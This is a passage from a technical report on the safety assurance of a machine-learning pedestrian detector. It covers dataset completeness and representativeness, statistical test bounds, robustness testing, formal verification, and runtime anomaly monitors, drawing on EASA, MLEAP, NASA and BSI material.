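|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every picture suits the task and lies inside the component's ODD | Compare each picture's recorded conditions with the ODD |
| Completeness | The dataset covers the whole ODD, including its limits | Divide the ODD into cells and count the pictures in each |
| Representativeness | Conditions occur as often as they will in service | Compare their frequencies with records of real driving |
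| Accuracy | Pictures, recorded conditions and labels are correct | Have a second team label a random sample without seeing the first labels |
| Balance | No important class or condition is too rare to learn or test | Count the examples of each and compare the error rates |

The first two tests work only if somebody recorded the conditions. In one of MLEAP's use cases, a model looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The ODD included both indoor and outdoor pictures, but the pictures weren't tagged as either, so nobody could have checked from the records whether the dataset had enough of each.

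### Covering combinations of conditions

EASA suggests the cell count as one way to assess completeness. Developers divide the range of each parameter into levels, and every combination of levels becomes a cell. Take four parameters of the detector's ODD with five levels each (all illustrative):

| Level | Light | Weather | Speed of the car | Distance to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low sun | Dry | 10–20 km/h | 0–8 m |
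| 1 | High sun | Light rain | 20–30 km/h | 8–16 m |
| 2 | Overcast | Heavy rain | 30–40 km/h | 16–24 m |
| 3 | Dusk | Fog | 40–50 km/h | 24–32 m |
| 4 | Street lighting | Light snow | 50–60 km/h | 32–40 m |

This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. A real ODD has far more than four parameters, and ten would give almost ten million combinations. A common way to reduce the number is pairwise coverage, in which every level of one parameter occurs at least once with every level of each other parameter. Four parameters form six pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 150 pairs of values to cover.

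Covering every pair of values takes only 25 cases, one for each combination of light and weather. In each case, the speed level is the light level plus the weather level, and the distance level is the light level plus twice the weather level. Both sums are replaced by their remainders after division by 5. Each case covers six pairs of values, and 25 × 6 = 150, so every pair occurs exactly once. Fewer cases would not be enough, because light and weather alone have 25 combinations.

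Some pairs do not occur in reality. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways. For the car, suppose the developers rule out high sun in fog. Removing the case that contains this pair also removes five other pairs that still need testing. Two new cases can cover those five, which brings the total to 26.

Pairwise coverage leaves most of the space untested. The 25 cases include only 4 per cent of the 625 full combinations and 20 per cent of the combinations of any three parameters. For example, street lighting and light rain occur together once, at 10–20 km/h with the person 8–16 metres away. Suppose lamps reflected in a wet road hide people more than 32 metres away. The set includes each pair of these three conditions but never all three together, so the test would not find the problem. Covering every combination of three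 parameters would take at least 125 cases.

Even covering all 625 cells would leave gaps inside each one. A dataset might have pictures of people at 33 metres and none at 39, yet the cell would count as covered. One picture per cell would also be far too few to estimate the miss rate there, and how many are enough is a statistical question about testing the model. Pairwise coverage therefore helps find missing data, but it is weak evidence that the detector works throughout its ODD.

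### Matching the road without neglecting rare cases

A complete dataset can still be unrepresentative. Suppose records show that drivers meet 20 per cent of pedestrians after dark, but only 120 of 1,000 pictures are dark. A chi-square test measures the mismatch by squaring the difference between the actual and expected count in each group, dividing by the expected count, and adding the results. Here the total is 80²/200 + 80²/800 = 40. If the pictures were a random sample of such encounters, the total would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a value of 40.

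EASA lists this test among several for simple parameters, but warns that such parameters may be too shallow for images. A dataset could have the right share of dark pictures and still come from only three streets. Nobody can list every possible background, so EASA also describes a more general check, a function that takes a dataset and estimates the probability that it comes from the intended conditions. To test the function, developers need data they know to be inside those conditions and data they know to be outside them, but they don't need labels.

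Representativeness also conflicts with balance. If 2 per cent of encounters with pedestrians happen at night in the rain, a representative set of 1,000 pedestrians contains about 20 seen in those conditions. Developers who want to train and test the detector properly in those conditions have to collect more, which makes the set less representative. The MLEAP Consortium regards this as a necessary trade-off, because a model can't learn rare cases correctly unless developers increase their share of the data.

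For testing, developers can collect a balanced set and then weight the results by how often drivers meet each condition. Suppose the detector misses 1 per cent of people in ordinary conditions and 10 per cent at night in the rain. A test set with equal numbers of each would give a miss rate of 5.5 per cent. If rainy nights make up 2 per cent of driving, the weighted rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or about 1.2 per cent. An assessor also needs to see the 10 per cent figure, because the average doesn't show a serious weakness that matters when deciding whether the car may drive on rainy nights.

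Developers can give rare examples more weight during training, as they did for the rarer kinds of damage in the aircraft damage model. This does not always help. MLEAP tried two remedies for imbalance on a collision-avoidance network, and neither clearly improved the network's results on new data.

### When the labels are wrong

Accuracy covers more than labels. EASA's examples of errors include using different cameras in development and in service, and deleting genuine data points as outliers. Kaakai and colleagues describe errors that are hard to find because the result looks normal. For example, a scaling mistake that turns a height of 20,000 feet into 2,000 moves the value from outside the ODD to inside it, so a range check accepts it.

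Label errors can hide a detector's failures because developers use the labels to judge it. Suppose a test set shows 1,020 people, but the labellers overlooked 20 who were in shadow. The detector misses 15 of the 1,000 labelled people, a rate of 1.5 per cent, which meets a limit of 2 per cent. If it also misses 12 of the 20 in shadow, its true miss rate is 27 in 1,020, or 2.6 per cent, which exceeds the limit. The eight people in shadow that it did find are wrongly counted as false detections. During training, the same kind of error makes the detector less likely to draw boxes around people in shadow.

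A second labelling team will find many random slips, but not mistakes that both teams make. If the instructions don't mention people half hidden behind parked cars, for example, both teams may leave them out and agree perfectly. The labelling requirements, which EASA asks applicants to write, refine and review, therefore matter as much as the labellers' care. One way to avoid shared mistakes is to stage some scenes with actors at measured positions, so that the correct labels don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the image.

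### Why developers need three datasets

EASA requires three separate datasets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. They use the test set to measure how well the chosen version performs.

A detector can do well on the pictures it was trained on and badly on new ones, so the training set is a poor measure of its performance. The validation set can also mislead when a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that each miss 3 per cent of people in the long run, and tests them all on the same 1,000 pedestrians. If the versions miss different people, the best of the 20 will typically miss about 2 per cent, purely by chance. The team picks that version and gets a figure that is too good, which it can correct only by testing on new pictures.

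For safety-related applications, EASA says that the test set should share no data point with the training and validation sets. This rule is too weak for video, because a camera that takes many pictures a second produces almost identical frames, and a random split would put one in the training set and the next in the test set. Developers should keep all frames from each journey, and preferably from each street, in a single set. The aircraft damage data has a similar problem. Its 440 lightning strikes for training came from 28 photographs, so splitting them by strike would put parts of the same photograph in different sets.

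EASA also warns that developers may need a new independent test set if the detector fails the test and they use the result to improve their data or training. It says the test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. A carmaker that expects several rounds of correction may therefore need to collect several sets of real pictures.

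### What MLEAP tried

EASA commissioned MLEAP partly to find out how applicants could demonstrate completeness and representativeness. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project. They began with small, simple datasets, moved on to larger ones they knew well, and finished with three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding aircraft damage, and avoiding collisions. For the data questions, they tried these approaches on the aviation uses:

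- Principal component analysis compresses the data into two or three dimensions, so that an expert can look for clusters and empty areas in a plot.
- Graph-based analysis goes through combinations of features to find those with few examples.
- Entropy-based analysis measures how complex the samples are, and can reveal regions so varied that the dataset probably has too few examples of them.
- Neuron coverage uses the trained network's own activity to judge which inputs the data has exercised.
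- Feature space characterisation examines where the samples lie, for instance in relation to the boundaries and centre of the possible values.
- The team also tried off-the-shelf tools and a risk-based approach.

The MLEAP Consortium rejected few of these methods, but concluded that none is enough alone. Most were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, so their results are indirect and experts have to interpret them. The team had identified more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties, from the type of model to the method of labelling, and no method it tested could isolate even some of them. The methods gave usable results on images and tables of numbers, but not on representations of speech. Experts are still needed, for example, to judge whether an empty area in a principal component analysis plot means missing data or a combination that never occurs,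 because the plot looks the same in both cases.

The consortium recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect before training, then using the trained model's behaviour to find where the data is weak. Developers must not use the test set for the second step, or it will no longer be independent. EASA had expected criteria for how and when to use each method, but the consortium describes its selection of methods as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. The project did not set a pass mark, so a carmaker and its assessor would still have to agree how full the cells must be.

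### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that an ODD lists only the parameters its writers thought of. The man carrying a sheet of cardboard in front of the braking car may be crossing in dry weather, in good light and 20 metres away. Every listed parameter is then in range, and the dataset may have thousands of pictures from that combination of conditions. But the ODD has no parameter for what people carry, and a completeness check can't find gaps in a parameter that isn't listed. The MLEAP Consortium acknowledges that measuring completeness objectively would require knowing everything that can happen.

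Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty data" for inputs that lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) as written but would lie outside it if it included another parameter. In their example, engineers describe an aircraft's take-off by altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) and leave out air temperature. In warmer air, the same speed gives a lower Mach number. Without the temperature, the model can receive an ordinary-looking pair of values and give a response meant for different conditions.

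Field data can help developers find conditions they overlooked. Werner and colleagues recommend searching existing datasets for such conditions, but warn against building the ODD from this data alone. Developers can also learn from products in service. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function specified up to Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. If nobody had thought of cargo aircraft, service records would show the higher speeds and the engineers could extend the range. This works well when a known parameter goes out of range, but the man with the cardboard would not show up that way. The carmaker could instead save the images whenever a driver brakes hard and the detector has drawn no box, although the car would have to fail to detect at least one person first.

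Developers can also revise the ODD repeatedly before release. EASA expects this and suggests that they could stop once the model or component meets certain performance requirements. This rule is reasonable for parameter ranges, but it does little to reveal missing parameters. If the developers used the same incomplete list of parameters to collect all their pictures, the detector can perform well on every picture even though a parameter is missing.

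The remaining option is to check inputs and outputs while the car is driving. Kaakai and colleagues doubt that this can catch novelty data in general, because if engineers could detect the missing feature, they would already have made it a parameter. They make an exception for outputs outside the permitted range, which a simple check can stop. Their argument is convincing for a model with two numerical inputs but less so for images, because an anomaly detector might flag an unusual shape that no engineer had named. A range check would still accept the object detector's empty list of boxes in the cardboard case, because an empty list is also the correct output for an empty road.

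## Testing the central model: what the data can prove

Even when a detector's training dataset is well specified, engineers still need a measurable requirement to show that the detector is good enough. They derive this requirement from what the whole car must do.

### From braking distance to miss rate

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. The braking rule acts when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres from the person at this speed. Suppose the brakes decelerate the car at 7 m/s² and the computer and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond (all numbers for the car are illustrative). The car then travels 2.8 metres during the delay and 13.8 metres while braking, which leaves about 4 metres to spare. At ten pictures a second, the car covers those 4 metres in three frames. The engineers can therefore define a miss as three frames in a row without a box, starting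 when the person is 21 metres away. At 60 km/h, the top speed in the ODD, the car has only one frame to spare, so the definition has to depend on speed.

The engineers also have to set a limit on how often the detector may miss a person. Hawkins derives such a limit for stop signs from the number of signs a car passes, and the same method works for pedestrians. If the vehicle team can tolerate one miss in 10,000 encounters with a person in the lane, the detector's miss rate must not exceed 0.01 per cent.

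Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this requirement. Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows somebody in the car's path. A detector that never draws a box is 99.9 per cent accurate, yet it misses the person in the remaining frame. An average can also hide a weakness on rainy nights or at 21 metres, where the car has to start braking. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) warn in a NASA study, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems*, that model performance metrics do not readily relate to safety objectives.

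Developers often score object detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that get a box. A detector that draws boxes more readily has higher recall but usually lower precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with a maximum of 1. mAP is the mean of the average precisions for each type of object.

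Hawkins combines three requirements on the traffic sign detector into a single threshold, an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The three requirements are a 95 per cent detection rate, a limit on false detections, and placement of each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The mAP threshold alone is weaker than the detection requirement, because a detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs and never draws a false box scores 0.90 but misses twice as many signs as the vehicle team allowed. Hawkins tells developers to justify the threshold against all three requirements, but measuring the miss rate separately as well would be safer.

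### The limit after zero failures

Suppose the carmaker tests the detector in n encounters and it misses nobody. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is x, and the encounters are independent, the probability of n successes is (1 − x)ⁿ, the formula that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use for software in general. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of x that makes this probability 5 per cent:

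(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, so x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector completes n test encounters without a miss, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true miss rate were above this limit, the detector would pass the test less than one time in twenty. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, a carmaker needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

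Showing a separate limit for each combination of conditions takes more tests. For one combination, it takes 299 tests without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. The detector's ODD has 625 combinations of light, weather, speed and distance, so covering them all takes 186,875 tests. That is six times as many as before, even though the limit is 100 times looser.

The detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. At a tenth of that rate, it has a 74 per cent chance. The carmaker can plan a test that allows one miss, but then needs about 47,000 encounters. It has to decide this in advance, because extending the test after each miss gives a bad detector extra chances to pass. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level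 analysis* (2020) uses samples large enough that a system better than the limit passes at least 80 per cent of the time, and describes the resulting numbers as practically manageable.

Stricter targets make testing impractical. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests, while showing that it is below 1 in a billion takes 3 billion. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that showing better-than-human safety would take about 5 billion frames in its most favourable scenario, even with redundant subsystems whose errors are weakly correlated.

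The 95 per cent is a property of the test, not the probability that this detector meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessor had good reason to believe beforehand. Salako and Zhao show how to calculate the minimum confidence that the assessor's earlier evidence and the test results together justify. Suppose the assessor is initially 10 per cent confident that the miss rate is 1 in 100,000 or better, and the detector then passes 30,000 independent tests. The assessor can now be at least 62 per cent confident that the detector meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. An initial confidence of 50 per cent raises that minimum to 94 per cent, and 90 per cent raises it to 99 per cent. Evidence about the data and the development process therefore still matters after the test.

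### When tests are not independent

Frames are much easier to collect than encounters. At ten frames a second, 50 minutes of video contains 30,000 frames. But if the detector misses a person in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. Salako and Zhao explain that software often fails in clusters because its inputs change gradually, so inputs that enter a region that causes failures can stay there for a while. Their example is an automated car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions.

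A standard correction estimates how many independent tests a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each video, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same video. If ρ is 0, the frames count as independent tests. If ρ is 1, every frame in a video gives the same result, so each video counts as one test. The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the average result.

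Suppose the 30,000 frames come from 100 videos of 300 frames each, and ρ is 0.1. The denominator is 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, so the frames are equivalent to about 970 independent tests. The upper limit rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

| 30,000 frames without a miss | ρ | Effective number of tests | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 videos of 300 frames | 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 100 videos of 300 frames | 0.01 | 7,500 | 0.04% |
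| 100 videos of 300 frames | 0.1 | 970 | 0.3% |
| 100 videos of 300 frames | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 videos of 10 frames | 0.1 | 15,800 | 0.02% |

The last row shows that the carmaker does much better with a few frames from each of many journeys. However, the formula does not account for similarities between videos, for instance when they all come from one city.

The carmaker can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, because all the results are the same. It could estimate ρ from an earlier version of the detector that did miss people, but the new version's misses may cluster differently. Salako and Zhao find scenarios in which a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a perfect record could come from a system that fails rarely but many times in a row. Salako and Zhao also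 find cases in which assuming independence does no harm.

### Robustness testing

Agogino and colleagues call a model robust if it keeps its intended behaviour when its input changes by a limited amount. To test this, developers can take a picture that the detector handles correctly, add more and more blur, noise or artificial fog, and record when the detector fails. They can reuse the original label because the person has not moved. But 100 versions of one picture are far from independent, so they can't count as 100 of the 30,000 tests.

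Developers can also search for the most harmful change. In projected gradient descent, a program calculates which small changes to the pixels would lower the detector's score the most, applies them, and repeats this many times while keeping the total change within a set limit. If the program finds a picture that makes the detector fail, the detector is not robust within that limit, but such a picture may exist even if the program doesn't find one.

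### Formal verification

Formal verification can rule out such a picture. A typical property is that the detector still finds the person in a given picture if the brightness of every pixel changes by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Even a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers, so nobody could test every combination of changes, and verification programs calculate with ranges of values instead.

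Suppose a network takes an input between 0 and 1, passes it through two identical neurons that leave it unchanged, and subtracts one result from the other. The answer is always 0. But a verifier that tracks the two neurons separately computes a range of 0 to 1 for each, which gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. This range is too wide to prove that the difference stays below 0.6. The verifier can split the input range in half. Within each half, each neuron's result varies by at most 0.5, so the difference is never more than 0.5, which proves the property. The best verifiers also track how neurons depend on each other, which gives narrower ranges, but a large network can still need an impractical number of splits.

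*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest between these programs. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

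The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the success rate is weak evidence about the largest ones. Almost a third of the problems used networks with about 4,000 parameters, while the largest network was used in 18, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. The main track also included an object detector, which is closer to the braking car example. To make it easier to verify, its developers replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network that takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to verify was that at least one box still identifies the object after a small change to the picture.

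It can be hard to verify that a network is robust even to small changes. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses image classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify. When each pixel could change by two brightness steps, one of these classified 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66 per cent both correct and robust. With eight steps, a classifier of the same design got 57 per cent right, and 35 per cent could be proved both correct and robust.

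Most of the image problems cover only small changes to a single picture, because nobody can describe all pictures of a pedestrian as a range of pixel values. Engineers can specify broader properties for networks with a few meaningful inputs. For example, each of the 45 small collision-avoidance networks in ACAS Xu has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so a requirement can state a range of those inputs and the advice that the network must give.

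A similar method for pictures puts an image generator in front of the network. In one set of problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly over a range of those five inputs. For the braking car, this could prove that the detector finds every pedestrian the generator can draw at 21 metres, but real pedestrians may look different.

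Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the contest gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and an early prototype had 955. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to the limit may not hold on the car's computer.

### The BSI traffic sign example

Hawkins's example for BSI shows how developers might combine these methods under ISO/PAS 8800. The work products for each stage are:

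| Stage | Work products |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of the input space, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur |
| Design | Architecture, development process, implemented AI component |
| Data | Dataset life cycle, dataset requirements, evidence from each phase, dataset safety analyses |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated AI system, validation report |

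The developers start with about 52,000 pictures of 43 types of traffic sign and set aside 20 per cent for internal testing. They take a YOLO network from an autonomous truck and train many versions of it. They reject the versions that fail the requirements on the internal test data and, from the rest, choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

People who did not develop the detector then put together a separate verification dataset. They include pictures of conditions at the extremes of the ODD and of difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they have no real pictures of these, they edit existing ones. ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass and fail criteria for every test case, and tests of the separate components and the integrated AI system.

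Fog is a particular concern for this car's camera, so the developers test the detector on images with increasing amounts of artificial haze. They use DeepCert, which provides both test results and formal verification. The chosen version keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. That level is an image-editing setting, so someone still has to work out what density of real fog it represents. If the detector doesn't perform well enough in the fog included in its ODD, the vehicle team can restrict the car to lighter fog.

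The robustness requirement covers four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes up to 1,728 combinations. Showing that the detector misses no more than 5 per cent of stop signs in one combination requires 59 independent pictures without a miss, so testing every combination would require about 102,000 pictures of stop signs. The internal test data has about 10,400 pictures of all 43 types of sign, an average of about six per combination. Hawkins does not claim a separate limit for each combination, and this dataset is too small to support one.

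### What NASA counts as evidence

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of development, such as a test report, together with a factual statement about it that others can check. For a model, they look for evidence of robustness and of generalisability, which is the ability to perform as required on new inputs from the ODD. They measure generalisability by the gap between performance on the training data and performance in service. Developers don't know performance in service beforehand, so they estimate it using the test data. If the detector misses 0.2 per cent of people in training and 0.5 per cent in testing, the estimated gap is 0.3 percentage points.

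Developers have to show that each performance metric suits the problem and follows from the requirements on the component and the wider system. The model then has to meet the required values after training, in its final version, and again after conversion to run on the aircraft's computer. Under these rules, developers of a traffic sign detector with an mAP of 0.90 would still have to argue that this score means it misses no more signs than the vehicle team allows.

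The study also accepts results from several kinds of analysis:

- Developers can look for rules inside the network, such as a pattern of active neurons that always leads to the same output. A verifier may be able to prove such a rule for many inputs at once.
- They can calculate how often a property holds if the inputs follow an assumed distribution.
- They can measure how many of the requirements their tests cover.

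Agogino and colleagues warn that random tests may reveal little about a well-trained component, so developers should also test extreme and unusual cases. The carmaker should count these tests separately, because the zero-failure bound assumes that each kind of case is as common in testing as in service. The study does not say how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. An assessor can use it to check what kinds of evidence are missing, but not to decide whether 30,000 tests are enough.

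### When the road differs from the test

The zero-failure bound applies to the car in service only if its encounters come from the same distribution as the test encounters. Agogino and colleagues point out that conditions in service rarely match those in development exactly, and that models usually perform worse when the two differ.

The difference can be large. According to Ladner and colleagues, a traffic sign network from the verification contest classified 96 per cent of German signs correctly, but only 88 per cent of Belgian signs and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed the types of sign that Germany does not share with the other two countries. In Hawkins's example, the developers collect their pictures in Germany for a car that will drive in the UK. They check that the cameras are comparable and remove signs that British roads do not have, but the Belgian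 result suggests that these precautions may not be enough.

Formal verification does not remove this problem, because a proof about small changes to a test picture does not apply to a scene unlike any of the test pictures. For the braking car, suppose 1 per cent of encounters involve people carrying large objects, and the detector misses 20 per cent of those people. These misses alone would give an overall miss rate of 0.2 per cent, 20 times the limit. The detector could still pass all 30,000 tests if none of them included such people.

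## Anomaly detectors around the central model

No set of test pictures can include every case like the man with the sheet of cardboard, so developers add monitors that run while the car is driving and raise an alarm when the pedestrian detector may be unreliable. A monitor that detects one kind of problem well may miss another entirely.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three kinds:

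- An ODD monitor checks whether measurable conditions, such as light, altitude or speed, are within their stated limits. In the braking car, it would raise an alarm at 70 km/h, because the ODD ends at 60.
- An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data. It might raise an alarm when a carnival float fills the road.
- An error detector looks for signs that the central model is getting the current input wrong, such as a box that disappears for one frame and then returns. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, because a model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly.

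An unusual input need not cause an error. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, imagines a network that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. If an eagle appears in the top left corner, the network should still give a good answer even though no training picture had an eagle, so an alarm from the anomaly detector would be pointless.

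Familiar inputs can also cause errors. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tested its pedestrian detector on 1,031 pictures in which the person touched the edge of the frame. The detector missed the person in 165 of them (16 per cent), although the developers had required the data to include partial views of people.

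The limits of the operational design domain (ODD) can differ from those of the training data. Dario and colleagues trained a network to find runways in pictures taken during landing. Only 64 per cent of their 12,212 training pictures were inside the ODD, so they removed the rest. Otherwise the network would have learned from conditions outside its intended use, and an out-of-distribution detector would have classified those conditions as normal.

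Many methods that researchers call out-of-distribution detection analyze the central model's internal values instead of the picture. Dario and colleagues class these as error detectors. An alarm could mean that the picture is unusual or that the model has processed an ordinary one incorrectly, so Dario and colleagues want developers to judge the methods by the errors they catch.

### Checking written limits

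ODD monitors are the easiest to assure because engineers can write each limit as an ordinary rule. For the runway network, the limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of no more than 10 degrees.

Engineers have used this kind of monitor on unmanned aircraft. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes monitors for limits on altitude, speed and location. Engineers can write a limit once and reuse it in simulations and flight tests, and the monitors' results helped them improve the aircraft's design. However, the monitors shared hardware with the flight controls, so one hardware fault could have affected both.

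*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), a paper from DLR, describes monitors that recognise hazardous situations and system faults in electric aircraft made by Volocopter. Their development has to follow strict aviation standards because the aircraft's safety depends on them. A tool called RTLola generates each monitor from a written specification. The researchers kept the generated monitor separate from the software that connects it to its surroundings, so they could use the same monitor on recorded flight data, in simulations with real hardware, and in test flights. This is good evidence that engineers can fit rule-based monitors into an aircraft programme, but it is little evidence about detecting unusual images, because nobody can write a rule for those.

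Even a simple monitoring rule can be hard to set. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a network that inspects photographs of welds at a Renault plant. The developers varied the brightness and blur of the photographs, found where the network's score dropped sharply, and set the monitor's limits there. The laboratory LNE then tested the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught 90 to 100 per cent of those with medium or severe degradation but raised too many false alarms.

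An ODD monitor also needs a measurement of every condition it checks. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their test pictures but left the recorded position and angles of the aircraft unchanged, so a monitor that reads only those values cannot detect the fog.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a much shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from the list. Developers train it on the same kind of pictures as the central model. It learns to rebuild those well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar picture. The usual measure is the mean squared error:

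e = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

N is the number of pixel values, xᵢ is a value in the original and x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the copy. The detector raises an alarm if e exceeds a threshold. SMIRK's autoencoder keeps about one number in 30. Its threshold is 0.004, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 per cent of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Averaging the squared error over a whole picture can hide a small object. SMIRK's camera takes pictures of 752 by 480 pixels, in which a distant child might cover 25 by 10 pixels, or 0.07 per cent of the picture. If the autoencoder's copy were wrong by half the brightness range at each of those pixels, the average would rise by only 0.5² × 0.0007, or less than 0.0002. Borg and colleagues found that an autoencoder given the whole picture could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a strange object. They tried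 three ways of cropping the picture around the detected object, and chose to stretch the contents of each box to the average proportions of a pedestrian.

The autoencoder needs only one frame, so it adds little delay. Its main weakness is that reconstruction error measures how hard a picture is to rebuild, not how likely the central model is to fail. The autoencoder could rebuild a plain sheet of cardboard well even if it has never seen one, and rebuild a harmless patterned coat poorly.

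### Distance in feature space

A second method uses numbers that the central model has already calculated. Its inner layers turn each picture into a list of values, called features, and developers measure how far a new picture's features are from those of the training pictures. They first calculate the mean μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a new picture with features f, the Mahalanobis distance is:

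d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, the formula also accounts for unusual combinations. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A picture with values (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, while one with (2, −2) has a distance of 6.3. Each value is equally unusual in both pictures, but the second combination almost never occurs.

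If the two features followed a normal distribution, 5 per cent of ordinary pictures would have a distance above 2.45. Real features seldom follow one closely, so developers usually run the model on ordinary pictures kept out of training and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable share of false alarms. The distance is available for every frame and takes little extra computing.

The method fails if the central model gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one. This is called feature collapse, and it happens because the model is trained to make only the distinctions its task requires. If the pedestrian detector gives the man with the cardboard the features of a parked van, the distance will be small and the anomaly detector will not raise an alarm.

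Valentin proposes a test for feature collapse. Developers choose a property, such as a person's distance from the camera, and remove the pictures with the highest and lowest 10 per cent of its values. They retrain the model and find the range that contains 98 per cent of its internal values for the remaining pictures. At most 2 per cent of the removed pictures may fall in that range. The test works only for properties that somebody recorded, so it probably wouldn't cover carried objects.

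In the runway study, Dario and colleagues use a simpler, related method. They collect the internal values that produce correct detections, sort them into groups and record the minimum and maximum of every value in each group. These ranges define a box around each group, and a new detection outside all the boxes raises an alarm.

### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

SafeML looks at a batch of recent inputs instead of a single frame. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, describe how it works:

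1. Before release, developers calculate the distribution of a property in the training data. For brightness, this gives the share of training pictures darker than each possible value.
2. In service, the system collects recent inputs in a buffer and calculates their distribution in the same way.
3. It measures the distance between the two distributions.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

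One of several possible measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_training(x) − F_recent(x)|

Suppose 20 per cent of training pictures are darker than some value, but 65 per cent of recent ones are. D is then at least 0.45. If nothing had changed, D would exceed about 0.115 only one time in twenty with 140 independent recent pictures and a much larger training set, so 0.45 is a clear alarm.

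A larger buffer can detect smaller changes but takes longer to fill. The original SafeML method included no guidance on buffer size or threshold. On an artificial dataset about an automated vehicle, one later method produced a recommended buffer size of 120 samples, and the method of Farhad and colleagues, which assumes less about the data, produced 140. At ten frames a second, 140 frames take 14 seconds to collect, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 190 metres in that time. SafeML could therefore help with a dirty lens or gradually thickening fog, but the man with the cardboard would be out of view before the buffer filled.

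Frames from one journey also resemble each other. The training data covers many streets, while the last 14 seconds may show only one, so an ordinary but shaded street could produce a large distance. Developers could sample frames further apart, but this would add even more delay.

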